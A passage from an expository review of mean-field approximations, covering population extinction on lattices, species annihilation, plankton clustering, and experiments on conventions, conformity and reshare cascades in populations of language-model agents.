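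When the birth and death rates were both 0.02, the equation correctly predicted decline, but its average density at time 1,000 was roughly five times too high. By then, about 92% of populations had gone extinct. The mean-field step again caused the error, this time because it ignores differences between runs. Crowding depends on S², and the equation replaces the average of S² over runs with the square of the average. If nearly all the remaining individuals live in 8% of the runs, they are far more crowded than the average over all runs suggests.

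Johnston and colleagues propose replacing the single average with the probability of every possible population size. With n individuals on N sites, the population grows by one at rate P_b × n × [1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1)] and shrinks by one at rate P_d × n. Populations that reach zero are removed from the system, so the total probability lost by time t is the probability of extinction by then. Johnston and colleagues then treat n/N as continuous, which replaces the separate equations for each population size with a single equation. Its solution is a distribution that drifts at roughly the mean-field rate and widens because births and deaths are random. It widens less on a larger lattice. For the 36-site test, the solution matched 10,000 simulated runs and took about 2 seconds to compute, compared with 12 minutes for the simulations.

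The new equation shows how strongly the risk of extinction depends on population size. With a birth rate of 0.05 and a death rate of 0.04, the mean-field equation predicts that a lattice of any size ends up 20% full. On 60 sites that is only 12 individuals, and the new equation gives a probability of extinction by time 2,000 close to 1. This probability falls steadily as the lattice grows to 300 sites.

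Averages are least informative when a population needs a minimum density to survive, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Johnston and colleagues modelled this on a lattice of 100 sites by giving isolated individuals a death rate of 0.04 and individuals with at least one neighbour a rate of 0.0025. In the mean-field equation, the survival threshold is then about 49 individuals. Of the populations that started with 49, about half were extinct by time 2,000 and the rest had grown close to the maximum the lattice could sustain, so none was near the average size. For populations that started with 40, the equation predicts near-extinction by time 400, yet about one in ten survived and grew to the same high level.

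The replacement still treats neighbouring sites as independent, so it fails when movement is slow. Johnston and colleagues expect that an accurate method for slow movement must combine pair correlations with the probability of extinction, but leave this to future work.

### The same number in different shapes

On a larger lattice, chance matters less and the arrangement of the population can determine whether it survives. In *Extinction of bistable populations is affected by the shape*, Li, Johnston and colleagues (2021) used a hexagonal lattice of 100 × 100 sites whose opposite edges join. An individual may give birth if more than 40% of the 60 sites within four steps of it are occupied, and may die if fewer are.

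The simulations started with 2,500 individuals, or 25% of the lattice, in three arrangements: scattered evenly, packed into a strip 25 sites wide, or packed into a 50 × 50 square. With one birth-or-death attempt per 1,000 movement attempts, all three populations died out. The strip and the square began with a local density far above the threshold, but individuals moved away and the density fell before births could replace them. The same fast movement makes the mean-field equation accurate. With eight birth-or-death attempts per 1,000 movement attempts, the strip and the square survived, while the evenly scattered population still died out.

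The shape of the cluster also matters. The next table shows what happens to fully packed groups at ten birth-or-death attempts per 1,000 moves, as calculated from the continuum equation.

| Share of lattice occupied at the start | Strip | Square | Circle | Square ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| 15% | Survives | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| 20% | Survives | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
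| 30% | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Individuals leaving a strip spread out in only one direction, while those leaving a square or circle spread out in two and thin out faster. The ring has both an inner and an outer edge, and at 20% its sides are only about nine sites thick. A formula that Lewis and Kareiva derived in 1993 for circular groups gives a minimum area of about 1,570 sites at these rates. The ring covers 2,000 sites and still dies out, so size alone is not enough to predict whether a cluster survives.

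Li and colleagues compared two averaged equations with simulations on a lattice. The well-mixed equation uses one density for the whole lattice and predicts extinction whenever that density starts below 40%. The continuum equation has a separate density at each point and lets individuals diffuse between points. It predicted the simulated outcomes well for populations that started in strips and squares, over a wide range of sizes and birth rates, with 40 runs for each combination. Chance affected the outcome only close to the boundary between survival and extinction. For evenly scattered populations, the simulated boundary was close to 40%, but it shifted somewhat as births became more frequent relative to movement, because newborns formed local clusters that sometimes rescued populations that started below the threshold.

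So averaging over a neighbourhood can introduce no serious error even when averaging over the whole lattice gives the wrong answer. To predict survival, an observer would need a map of local densities and the ratio of births to moves. *Demographic effects of aggregation in the presence of a component Allee effect* (2023) suggests that such clumping might explain field reports of animals persisting at very low overall densities.

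How individuals respond to crowding also shifts the boundary. Li, Buenzli and Simpson (2021), in *Interpreting how nonlinear diffusion affects the fate of bistable populations*, kept the threshold at 40% and allowed six birth-or-death attempts per 1,000 moves. Under all three movement rules, strips 10 sites wide died out and strips 30 sites wide survived. Strips 20 sites wide survived under the standard rule and when crowding slowed movement more than usual, but died out when crowding slowed movement less, because they spread out faster. The simulations agreed with the continuum equation here too.

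### Two species that destroy each other

Separation into regions can also keep particles alive when none are born. Suppose A and B particles wander at random, and an A and a B annihilate on contact. *Symmetry and species segregation in diffusion-limited pair annihilation* traces the problem to Ovchinnikov and Zeldovich and to later work by Toussaint and Wilczek, published in 1983. They were thinking of matter and antimatter, and asked whether some regions might end up with only matter.

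If both species have the same average density a, the mean-field equation is da/dt = −λa², where λ is the reaction rate. Its solution approaches 1/(λt), so the density falls as 1/t.

The equation leaves out the random unevenness of the starting positions. Each annihilation removes one A and one B, so it never changes the difference between their numbers, and only diffusion can even that difference out. Consider a block L sites wide in d dimensions, with an average of one particle of each species per site. It holds about L^d of each, and by chance the two counts differ by about L^(d/2). In time t a particle wanders roughly √t sites, which is enough for the particles in a block of that width to meet. The rarer species disappears and the surplus of the other remains, with a density of

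L^(d/2) / L^d = L^(−d/2) = t^(−d/4).

*Field Theory Approaches to Nonequilibrium Dynamics* derives the same law from the diffusion equation and shows that it holds below four dimensions.

In two dimensions at t = 10,000, ignoring constants, the blocks are 100 sites wide and contain 10,000 sites. Each started with about 10,000 particles of each species and a surplus of about 100 of one species. The remaining density is therefore 100/10,000, or 0.01, which is a hundred times the mean-field prediction of 0.0001. For the same t, the ratio would be 1,000 in one dimension and 10 in three, and in four dimensions the two laws coincide.

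By then the species occupy separate regions and annihilate only along the borders. A and B both have positive average densities, but each region contains only one of them, as in the two segregated rooms. Counting each species block by block, rather than in total, would reveal this. *Fluctuations and correlations in chemical reaction kinetics and population dynamics* (2018) notes that mean-field equations with local densities and diffusion fully describe the segregation. As with the strips and squares, the error comes from using one density for the whole system.

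The result depends on having exactly two species. Hilhorst, Deloubrière and colleagues found in *Segregation in diffusion-limited multispecies pair annihilation* that when three or more species all annihilate one another in two or more dimensions, they stay mixed and the density falls as 1/t again. With three species, a B can annihilate with either an A or a C, so reactions no longer preserve the difference between the counts of any two species.

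Correlation can slow annihilation even with a single species. On a line, particles that annihilate their own kind soon eliminate their close neighbours, and the survivors are too far apart to meet often. Their density falls as t^(−1/2) instead of 1/t. Experimenters have observed this decay for a limited period in laser-created excitons, packets of energy that move along polymer chains.

### Clusters in a stirred fluid

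Stirring separates neighbours much faster than random movement, so one might expect it to make a population well mixed. Young, Roberts and Stuhne (2001) tested this in *Reproductive pair correlations and the clustering of organisms* with 20,000 simulated "Brownian bugs", a simple model of plankton. In each cycle, every bug split in two or died, with equal probability, and then the bugs took small random steps.

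The continuum equation predicts that evenly spread bugs will stay evenly spread. In the simulation without stirring they gathered into clusters, because a bug can die anywhere but can be born only beside a parent. Most families also die out. With even odds of splitting or dying, a family has about a 0.2% chance of lasting 1,000 cycles, so only about 40 of the original 20,000 bugs should have descendants by then, averaging 500 descendants each. The density is still uniform when averaged over many runs, which Young and colleagues call the "correct (but useless) answer".

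They then added a flow that pulled neighbouring bugs apart exponentially fast. The clusters stretched into long filaments but did not disappear. When bugs neither reproduced nor died, the same flow left them evenly spread. An equation for pairs of bugs described the pattern well at larger distances, where stirring increased the number of pairs, but failed at distances close to the length of a bug's random step.

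In their lecture notes *Spatial Patterns in Chemically and Biologically Reacting Flows*, Hernández-García, López and Neufeld describe this kind of clustering as survival where the continuum equation predicts extinction, and add that the survival persists under stirring. The simulations by Young and colleagues do not show such survival. When birth and death are equally likely, the continuum equation predicts a constant population, whereas the simulated bugs are certain to die out eventually. Young and colleagues avoided extinction by starting with many more bugs than there were generations. Clustering also could not have improved the bugs' expected growth, since no bug's chance of reproducing depended on the others.

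The case for filaments keeping a population going is stronger when growth depends on local density. Hernández-García and colleagues describe models in which a plankton bloom starts only where a disturbance exceeds a threshold. Very fast stirring thins the blooming patch until it falls below the threshold and the bloom ends. At intermediate speeds, growth makes up for the thinning, so the filament keeps a steady width while the flow lengthens and folds it. The bloom eventually fills the whole system before it subsides, although without stirring or diffusion it would have stayed where it began. The notes compare this with a satellite image of a chlorophyll filament in the Southern Ocean, taken 42 days after researchers fertilized a patch of water there.

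## Language-model agents that meet at random

On a lattice, the mean-field equation becomes accurate when individuals move fast enough to keep changing neighbours. With language-model agents, an experimenter can draw a new pair at random for every interaction. This makes the population well-mixed, so a mean-field equation should predict its behaviour if the population is large, and in the experiments so far it mostly does. Averaging the preferences that agents show when researchers test them one at a time is simpler, but fails to predict the population's behaviour.

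### The naming game

Many of these experiments use the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on a shared word. Two agents drawn at random each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent then sees the other's word and remembers its last few games. The rules reward only agreement within a pair, but the whole group usually ends up using the same word.

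Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all instances of the same language model. The words were single letters from a list of ten. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each remembered five games. The prompt did not mention a group, so it read as if the agent were playing one partner repeatedly. Three of the four models tested settled on a common letter within 15 rounds of play, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement at about the same speed.

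Some letters won far more often than others, though each would have won equally often if the letters were interchangeable. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups settled on "A" because most agents picked it on their first move. But with the list of ten letters, which did not include "A", individual Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no detectable preference on their first move, and their groups still favoured particular letters.

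### How neutral agents form a biased group

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined how Llama 3.1 agents chose in their first three games. With an empty memory, an agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with choosing either letter with equal probability. In the second game, agents nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a failure. Averaged over the possible memories, the probability of M was 48.7%, again too close to 50% to count as a preference. In the third game, it rose to 56.3%.

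The bias came from agents treating the two letters differently after mixed experiences. An agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner using M switched to M 94% of the time, while one that had matched on M and then met a partner using Q switched to Q only 84% of the time. The difference was larger after two failures. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q with probability only 0.45.

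A test of isolated agents cannot detect this asymmetry, because an agent with an empty memory has no mixed experience to respond to. Giving a single agent an invented history would reveal it. Once the asymmetry exists, it reinforces itself because agents meet M more often, match on it more often and keep it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. In theoretical models, such a minority needs to make up 10–40% of a population to convert the rest, and an experiment with human subjects supported a figure of 25%. For language models the figure ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups gave up the weaker letter without any committed agents. The share of agents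 using the current letter was 100% at the start in every case, so that average could not show how robust a convention was.

### Eleven word pairs

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the two-word game to much larger groups. Querying a model for every move would have been too expensive, so they queried it in advance for every possible memory. Each game has four possible outcomes, since both players choose between two words, and an agent remembers up to five games, so there are 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. For each memory, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each word, and the simulated agents drew their words from these stored probabilities.

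In a 2025 preprint of the study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues checked the shortcut against live answers from Phi-4, a Microsoft model. When the agents remembered three games, the stored and live probabilities differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% significance level. Group outcomes in live runs also closely matched the simulations in the three cases they compared.

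The main study covers GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of socially loaded words such as "her" and "his". Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair. Some groups amplified a preference that individual agents already had. Others became biased even though their individual agents were neutral, as Ashery and colleagues had found. Still others reversed the individual preference. For example, a single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settle on "gay" more often.

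The reversals rule out any formula that predicts a group's choice by simply strengthening the individual preference. The results for the pair "her" and "his" rule out any formula that takes only the individual preference as input. Individual agents from all four models have nearly identical tendencies on this pair, but Qwen and Phi groups converge on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converge on "his". The older theoretical version of the game, in which each agent has a fixed bias that memory does not change, produces amplification but neither of the other two effects.

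"Bias" here means a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what their group adopts. Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment and distinguish it from misalignment with human values.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

The larger the group, the more often the same word won. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

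A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Individual GPT-4o agents are neutral between "White" and "African", so early in the game about half should be using "African", with a random deviation that shrinks as one over the square root of the group size. Suppose the group settles on "African" whenever the early share is above 40%, and on "White" otherwise.

| Agents | Typical random deviation in the early share | Runs ending on "African", rough calculation | Runs ending on "African", simulations by Flint and colleagues |
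|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 64% | 60% |
| 10 | 16 points | 74% | 72% |
| 100 | 5 points | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 100% | 100% |

The 40% is chosen to fit, and chance still matters after the first few games, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a slight advantage for one word can become a certainty in a large group without any agent behaving differently, because the noise that could overcome the advantage averages out.

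Tests on small groups can therefore mislead. A developer who tried ten GPT-4o agents would see both outcomes regularly and might conclude that the group had only a mild bias, whereas a thousand copies of the same agent would give one answer every time. One of the researchers, quoted by City St George's, the London university that led the study, recommends testing across the whole range of group sizes, since behaviour can change qualitatively with size.

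### The rate equation

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with a mean-field equation. Number the possible memories, and let x_k be the share of agents that have memory k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The term −x_k describes agents leaving memory k, since every game adds something new to an agent's memory. The double sum describes agents arriving at memory k, where x_i x_j is the chance that a random pair consists of an agent with memory i and a partner with memory j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent has memory k after they play. The values of P_k(i, j) come directly from the language model's stored answers.

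The mean-field step uses the product x_i x_j, which leaves out the covariance between two agents that remember the same game. In a group of 24, an agent has about a 20% chance of meeting the same partner again within its next five games, while it still remembers their first game. In a group of 10,000 the chance is 0.05%, so the covariance is negligible.

The equation therefore averages over who meets whom, which is harmless when pairs are random, but it keeps the full distribution of memories. The individual preference is a much cruder summary. It uses only the model's answer for the empty memory, which is one of 1,365 memories and which no agent has after its first game.

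The equation also shows whether a consensus is stable once everyone remembers only one word. It is stable if a few deviating agents return to that word, and unstable if they start a shift to the other. In the stability calculations in the 2025 preprint by Flint and colleagues, both words give a stable consensus for every word pair with GPT-4o and Phi-4. Which word wins then depends on which side of a boundary the group starts, and the 40% above was a stand-in for that boundary. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable. The equation predicts that a large group will keep using both words, and large simulated groups do.

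The rate equation is much less useful for small groups. It predicts a single outcome for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", but 28% of groups of ten settle on the other word. Similarly, some small lattice populations died out when the equation predicted survival. The rate equation also assumes that all agents are the same model and that any two can meet, so it cannot represent agents whose responses depend on how many contacts they have.

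### When every agent sees the whole group

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied agents that see the whole group's opinions instead of one partner's. They found that the majority's influence weakens as the group grows, until agreement becomes practically unattainable. According to ScienceAlert, an online science magazine, the version published in 2026 puts this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

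The mathematics is easier to see in later work with the same kind of set-up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, using nine models. At each step they picked one agent at random, told it the current opinions of all the others and asked which side it supported. Let m be the group's net opinion, which is +1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 for an even split. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the formula

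P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The number h measures the agent's own leaning, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. A large group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. This is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom responds to the average direction of all the others. The model is an approximation for a real magnet, but it describes this experiment literally because each agent responds to the state of the whole group.

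If agents have no leaning of their own (h = 0), the equation has a solution with a lasting majority only when β is above 1. If the pull β weakens as the group grows, it will eventually fall below 1, which fits the limit De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found.

When β is well above 1, the group can also get stuck on the side that its members do not favour. With β = 2 and a mild leaning towards the first opinion, h = 0.1, a group that starts with more than about 40% support for that opinion moves to m = 0.97, close to unanimity. With less support, it moves to −0.93 and stays there. If h rises to 0.2, the contrary majority survives at −0.87. Near h = 0.27 it disappears, and the group jumps suddenly to the favoured side, even though the equation is smooth. At h = 0.3, the group settles at 0.99.

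De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested with Google's Gemma 3 fell in the range where a majority for the disfavoured opinion can persist. To check this prediction, they started groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The calculated boundary of the range separated the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that moved to the favoured one.

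The experiments also included stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion and were later removed. On one question, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50 Gemma agents, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The ordinary agents had no memory, so the only record of the intervention was the current mix of opinions.

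### Friendly and unfriendly neighbours

In the study by El and colleagues, each agent kept the same friendly and unfriendly neighbours throughout, rather than meeting others at random. The questions were either mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements to agree or disagree with. For the mathematics problems, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, and for the political statements, each had its own short personal profile.

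The model that El and colleagues fitted comes from the Ising model, which describes a magnet whose atoms respond to their neighbours and not to the average atom. It can be written as

probability of yes = σ(g + a × F + b × U).

F is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions, counting each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and U is the same sum for the unfriendly neighbours. The number g is the agent's own predisposition, which the model estimates from the text of the question and the agent's profile. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

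The fitted weights for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics problems are a = 3.03 for friendly neighbours and b = 0.18 for unfriendly ones. An agent with no predisposition whose only neighbour says yes will also say yes 95% of the time if that neighbour is friendly and 54% of the time if it is unfriendly. The unfriendly label removed most of a neighbour's influence but didn't reverse it. Across the four main models, a was between 0.99 and 3.03 and b between −0.47 and 0.73. This explains why the cruder rule, which gave friendly and unfriendly neighbours equal and opposite influence, often did worse than the plain community average. It also helps explain why communities tended towards consensus, since two opposing camps need some repulsion to stay apart.

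A rule that ignored interaction and used only the predisposition g scored about 50, no better than chance, for three of the four models and about 60 for Gemma. Interaction therefore mattered a lot, but forecasting over many rounds was still hard. When the full model predicted all eight rounds from the opening opinions, it scored only 4 to 13 points higher than a forecast that no opinion would ever change.

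The model that El and colleagues fitted on random networks generalised to GPT-4o-mini communities on three other types of network, with next-round scores between 85 and 98. It also worked on a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with next-round scores of about 80.

Even a better model could not remove all of the remaining error. El and colleagues ran each set-up four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. They therefore also checked whether the model predicted the right mix of outcomes, such as how many communities would keep their initial majority and how many would stay split. The model got this mix roughly right, with predicted shares off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, even though it overstated how often individual agents switched back and forth.

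The model is limited to yes-or-no opinions on a fixed network, and it ignores everything in a message except which side it takes. Agents see only the latest messages, which leaves out the accumulated memory that produced the group bias in the naming game. The fitted weights also average over differences between neighbours. When El and colleagues fitted separate weights for neighbours with right and wrong answers, friendly neighbours with the right answer had more influence than those with the wrong answer in all four models.

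### A smooth law that found no application

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the independent researcher Cheng Qian tested a different kind of mean-field prediction, about whether a population responds gradually to incentives. Qian published the predictions and pass marks before running the experiment.

Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 was where a supposed controller wanted them, and it paid a bonus γ. A competing reward was zero at position 0 and rose to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents also earned 1 point for sharing a position with neighbours. The law under test states that the population's average distance from position 0 is proportional to

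V × g / γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stays the same, tripling the bonus should cut the distance to a third.

Qian ran nine combinations of g and γ, eight times each. The table gives the average distance from position 0.

| Bonus at position 0 | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

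Every agent in every run went to position 0 when the bonus was larger than the peak reward, and nearly all runs ended on or near the peak when it was smaller, with no gradual change in between.

The agents also lost almost all their diversity. Agents spread evenly over the positions would have a variance V of 21.25, and Qian had decided in advance that the law could apply only if V stayed above 5.31. V was lower than that in all 72 runs, with a median of 0, so none of them could test the law. Qian describes it as "retired, not falsified".

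The result is good evidence against using a gradual law for populations like this one. It is weaker evidence about language-model agents in general, because the design gave them little reason to spread out. All 20 were instances of one model with the same goal, and the prompt listed the reward for each position. A single agent that chose the position with the highest reward would also jump from 12 to 0 when the bonus overtook the peak reward, so the jump does not require interaction. Agents with different profiles can behave differently. Some of the communities that El and colleagues studied stayed split to the end. In one of Qian's earlier experiments, agents running on a much smaller model stayed scattered almost evenly whatever the rewards were.

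The result does not refute mean-field models in general. The law that Qian tested assumes that small changes in incentives have proportionally small effects, but not all mean-field models do. The Curie–Weiss equation, for example, predicts abrupt jumps, two stable outcomes and dependence on the starting point. Flint and colleagues' rate equation also allows two stable outcomes. Both equations agreed with experiments on language-model agents.

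Qian suggests that interventions on such populations either switch them to another outcome or do nothing. In a follow-up labelled exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not bring the agents to position 0, while lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 brought all of them there in all eight runs. But the bonus rose by only 8%, and g fell by 71%. Lowering g reduced the peak reward from 8.4 to 2.4, well below the bonus. The bonus would have had to rise by more than 40% to exceed the original peak.

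The most informative runs are those in which the two payments were similar. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended with average positions between about 10 and 15, and one ended at 0.25. That exception is visible only in the separate results, not in the overall average of 10.6. Eight runs are too few to show how common such exceptions are, since one in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. With 1,000 runs, the number Flint and colleagues used for each combination, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way.

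## Posts spreading through networks of AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, language-model agents either met partners at random or saw the opinions of the whole group, so they were all in the same situation. On a social network, each agent sees only what its own contacts do, and some agents have many more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether a mean-field theory can still predict the behavior of such a population.

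In the simulation, posts spread among 1,000 agents. At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called seeds, share the post. Any other agent with a contact that has shared it then receives a prompt containing the post and a statement that m of the k accounts the agent follows support it. The prompt instructs the agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and asks whether it would reshare the post, yes or no. An agent that answers no is prompted again each time another of its contacts shares, but it has no memory of its earlier answer. Agents cannot undo a share, and the cascade ends after a round with no new sharers.

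All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

Baumann and Starnini used two types of network. In a random network, every pair of agents has the same small chance of a link, so most agents have close to the average number of contacts. They used a sparse random network with an average of two contacts and a denser one with an average of five. No agent in either had more than 18 contacts. The other type grows by adding agents one at a time, each of which links to three existing agents and favours those that already have many links. This produces a heavy-tailed distribution of contacts, dominated by highly connected agents called hubs. In their network of this type, about 71% of agents had between three and five contacts,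 while the largest hub had 155.

### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini first measured how a single agent responds. They sent the model the same prompt 200 times for each post and each combination of m and k, and recorded the fraction of yes answers, f(m, k). Because k is the agent's degree, they call this the degree-resolved response.

An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on more than m/k, the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. The chance was at most 0.01 with 2 sharers among 10 contacts, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, with 20 among 100. Many classic models of contagion assume that only the fraction matters, which would make the chance the same in both cases.

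A fixed number of sharers doesn't explain the responses either. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of those contacts had shared, or roughly 30%. Agents with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18, or about 10%.

The posts differed most for agents with few contacts.

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 2 contacts has shared | When 1 of 3 has shared | Fraction of 20 contacts needed for a 50% chance |
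|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 29% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | 34% |
| The police should be defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 32% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 28% |

On the sparse random network, where most agents have very few contacts, the gun post spread from far fewer seeds than the other three posts. Testing only agents with 20 contacts would miss this difference, because the four posts appear about equally contagious there.

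### From one decision to a cascade

An agent whose contacts share one after another makes several decisions. It has shared by the end unless it said no every time, so the probability that an agent with m sharing contacts has shared is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Suppose an agent with five contacts decides whether to share a post each time one of them shares it, until it says yes. It says yes with probability 0.05 when one contact has shared, 0.47 when two have and 0.90 when three have. Once three have shared, the probability that the agent has too is 1 − 0.95 × 0.53 × 0.10, or about 95%. Repetition matters most for hubs. With up to 20 decisions and only a 5% chance of sharing at each, an agent shares 64% of the time.

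How many contacts will share depends on how many of their own contacts share, and so on through the network. To calculate this, Baumann and Starnini used a mean-field theory of cascades that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. The theory reduces the problem to one unknown, q, the probability that the agent at the far end of a randomly chosen link shares without any influence from the agent at the near end.

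That agent is a seed with probability ρ. If it is not a seed, its other contacts may have persuaded it. An agent with k contacts has k − 1 others, each also at the far end of a link, so each shares with the same probability q. The number of sharers among them, m, is distributed like the number of heads in k − 1 tosses of a biased coin. Averaging F(m, k) over this distribution gives A(k, q), the probability that the other contacts persuade the agent.

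A link is more likely to lead to an agent with many contacts. If half the agents have one contact and half have nine, then 90% of link ends belong to those with nine. Let w_k be the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ_k w_k A(k, q).

This is called a self-consistency equation because the value of q put in on the right must come out on the left. It can be solved by starting with q = 0, calculating the right-hand side, and putting the result back in until it stops changing. The final fraction of agents that have shared the post follows from the same calculation, but with all k contacts included and each degree weighted by how many agents have it.

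Suppose every agent has five contacts, shares with the probabilities in the example above, and always shares once four contacts have. If 10% of agents are seeds, the first step gives q = 0.10. The other contacts then persuade an agent about 4% of the time, which raises q to 0.14, and the next step raises it to 0.16. With slightly fewer seeds the process would soon stall, but here it continues until everyone has shared.

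| Seeds | Solution for q | Final share of agents that have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 9% |
| 8% | 0.16 | 19% |
| 9% | 0.22 | 27% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 100% |

The tipping point is just above 9%. Beyond it, the equation no longer has a solution at a low value of q, where the cascade would stop.

The mean-field step is to assume that an agent's other contacts share independently of one another. This is reasonable when those contacts are not linked to each other, which is nearly true of the networks in the study. With the degree-resolved response, the theory reproduced the cascades in the full language-model simulations with good accuracy on all three networks, including the seed fraction at which the cascades tipped.

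### What the degree average gets wrong

Measuring the response at every degree took about two million queries per post. Using one response for all agents would take far fewer queries, so Baumann and Starnini tested this simplification. They treated the response at each degree as a function of the fraction m/k, averaged these functions over all the degrees in the network, and gave every agent this degree-averaged response. They left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

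In most cases, the degree average predicted too much spread because it gave too much weight to highly connected agents. In the hub-dominated network, for example, agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but have 94% of the weight in the average, because most of the distinct degrees in the network are in that range. These hubs share a post after only a small fraction of their contacts have shared it, so the average makes ordinary agents respond almost like hubs. For the post about limiting migration, the averaged response reaches 50% when about 20% of contacts have shared, whereas agents with three to five contacts need between 37% and 46%. The average predicted that seeding 1% of agents or fewer would start a cascade through most of the network, while the degree-resolved response required between 4% and 13%.

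By contrast, the degree-averaged response did not predict the large cascade of the gun post on the sparse random network. The cascade occurred in the full simulations, and with the degree-resolved response, seeding about 1.6% of the agents was enough for the post to reach 73% of them. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shares this post with probability 0.82, but the averaged response gives 0.45 because it includes agents with more contacts, which need more than one sharer to respond strongly.

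To measure the error from using the degree average, Baumann and Starnini compared the final share of sharers under the two responses and averaged the absolute difference over seed fractions from 0.5% to 30%. On the hub-dominated network, the error was between 0.17 and 0.38 of the population, depending on the post. The error is zero when all agents have the same degree, because averaging over degree then changes nothing. Starting from such a network, they moved links so that some agents gained contacts and others lost them, while the mean stayed at seven. The error grew for all four posts, to between 0.17 and 0.30.

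These errors are large partly because the average gives a degree held by a single hub as much weight as one held by hundreds of agents. A survey of randomly chosen agents would instead weight each degree by the number of agents that have it. According to the mean-field theory, this reduces the error on the hub-dominated network, averaged over the four posts, from about 0.25 to 0.11. Weighting each degree by how often a link leads to it reduces the error to 0.09. Neither weighting eliminates the error, and both make the predictions worse for some posts on the random networks.

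Another shortcut is to measure the response in one large group, as De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia did in their work on group size. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, seeding it with 0.5% of agents was enough to reach at least half of every network, because one sharer among three contacts is a larger fraction than an agent with 155 contacts needs. When they matched the number of sharers instead, the post hardly spread beyond the seeds, because an agent with three contacts can never see a dozen sharers.

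### Why no single factor corrects the error

If the degree average were always wrong by a predictable amount, a correction factor would be cheaper than measuring every degree. Baumann and Starnini derived a formula for the error to see whether such a factor could exist. To a first approximation,

error ≈ Σ W(m, k) × δF(m, k),

where the sum runs over all combinations of m and k. δF is the difference between the degree-resolved and degree-averaged versions of F. The weight W is never negative, and it is largest for the combinations that agents meet most often during the cascade.

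The error therefore depends on the numbers of contacts at which the two responses differ. Even a small difference for agents with three contacts can be decisive on a sparse network, while a large difference for agents with 50 contacts has no effect if no agent has that many. The sign of the error can also change, as it did for the gun post, so no single positive factor can correct both the overestimates and the underestimates.

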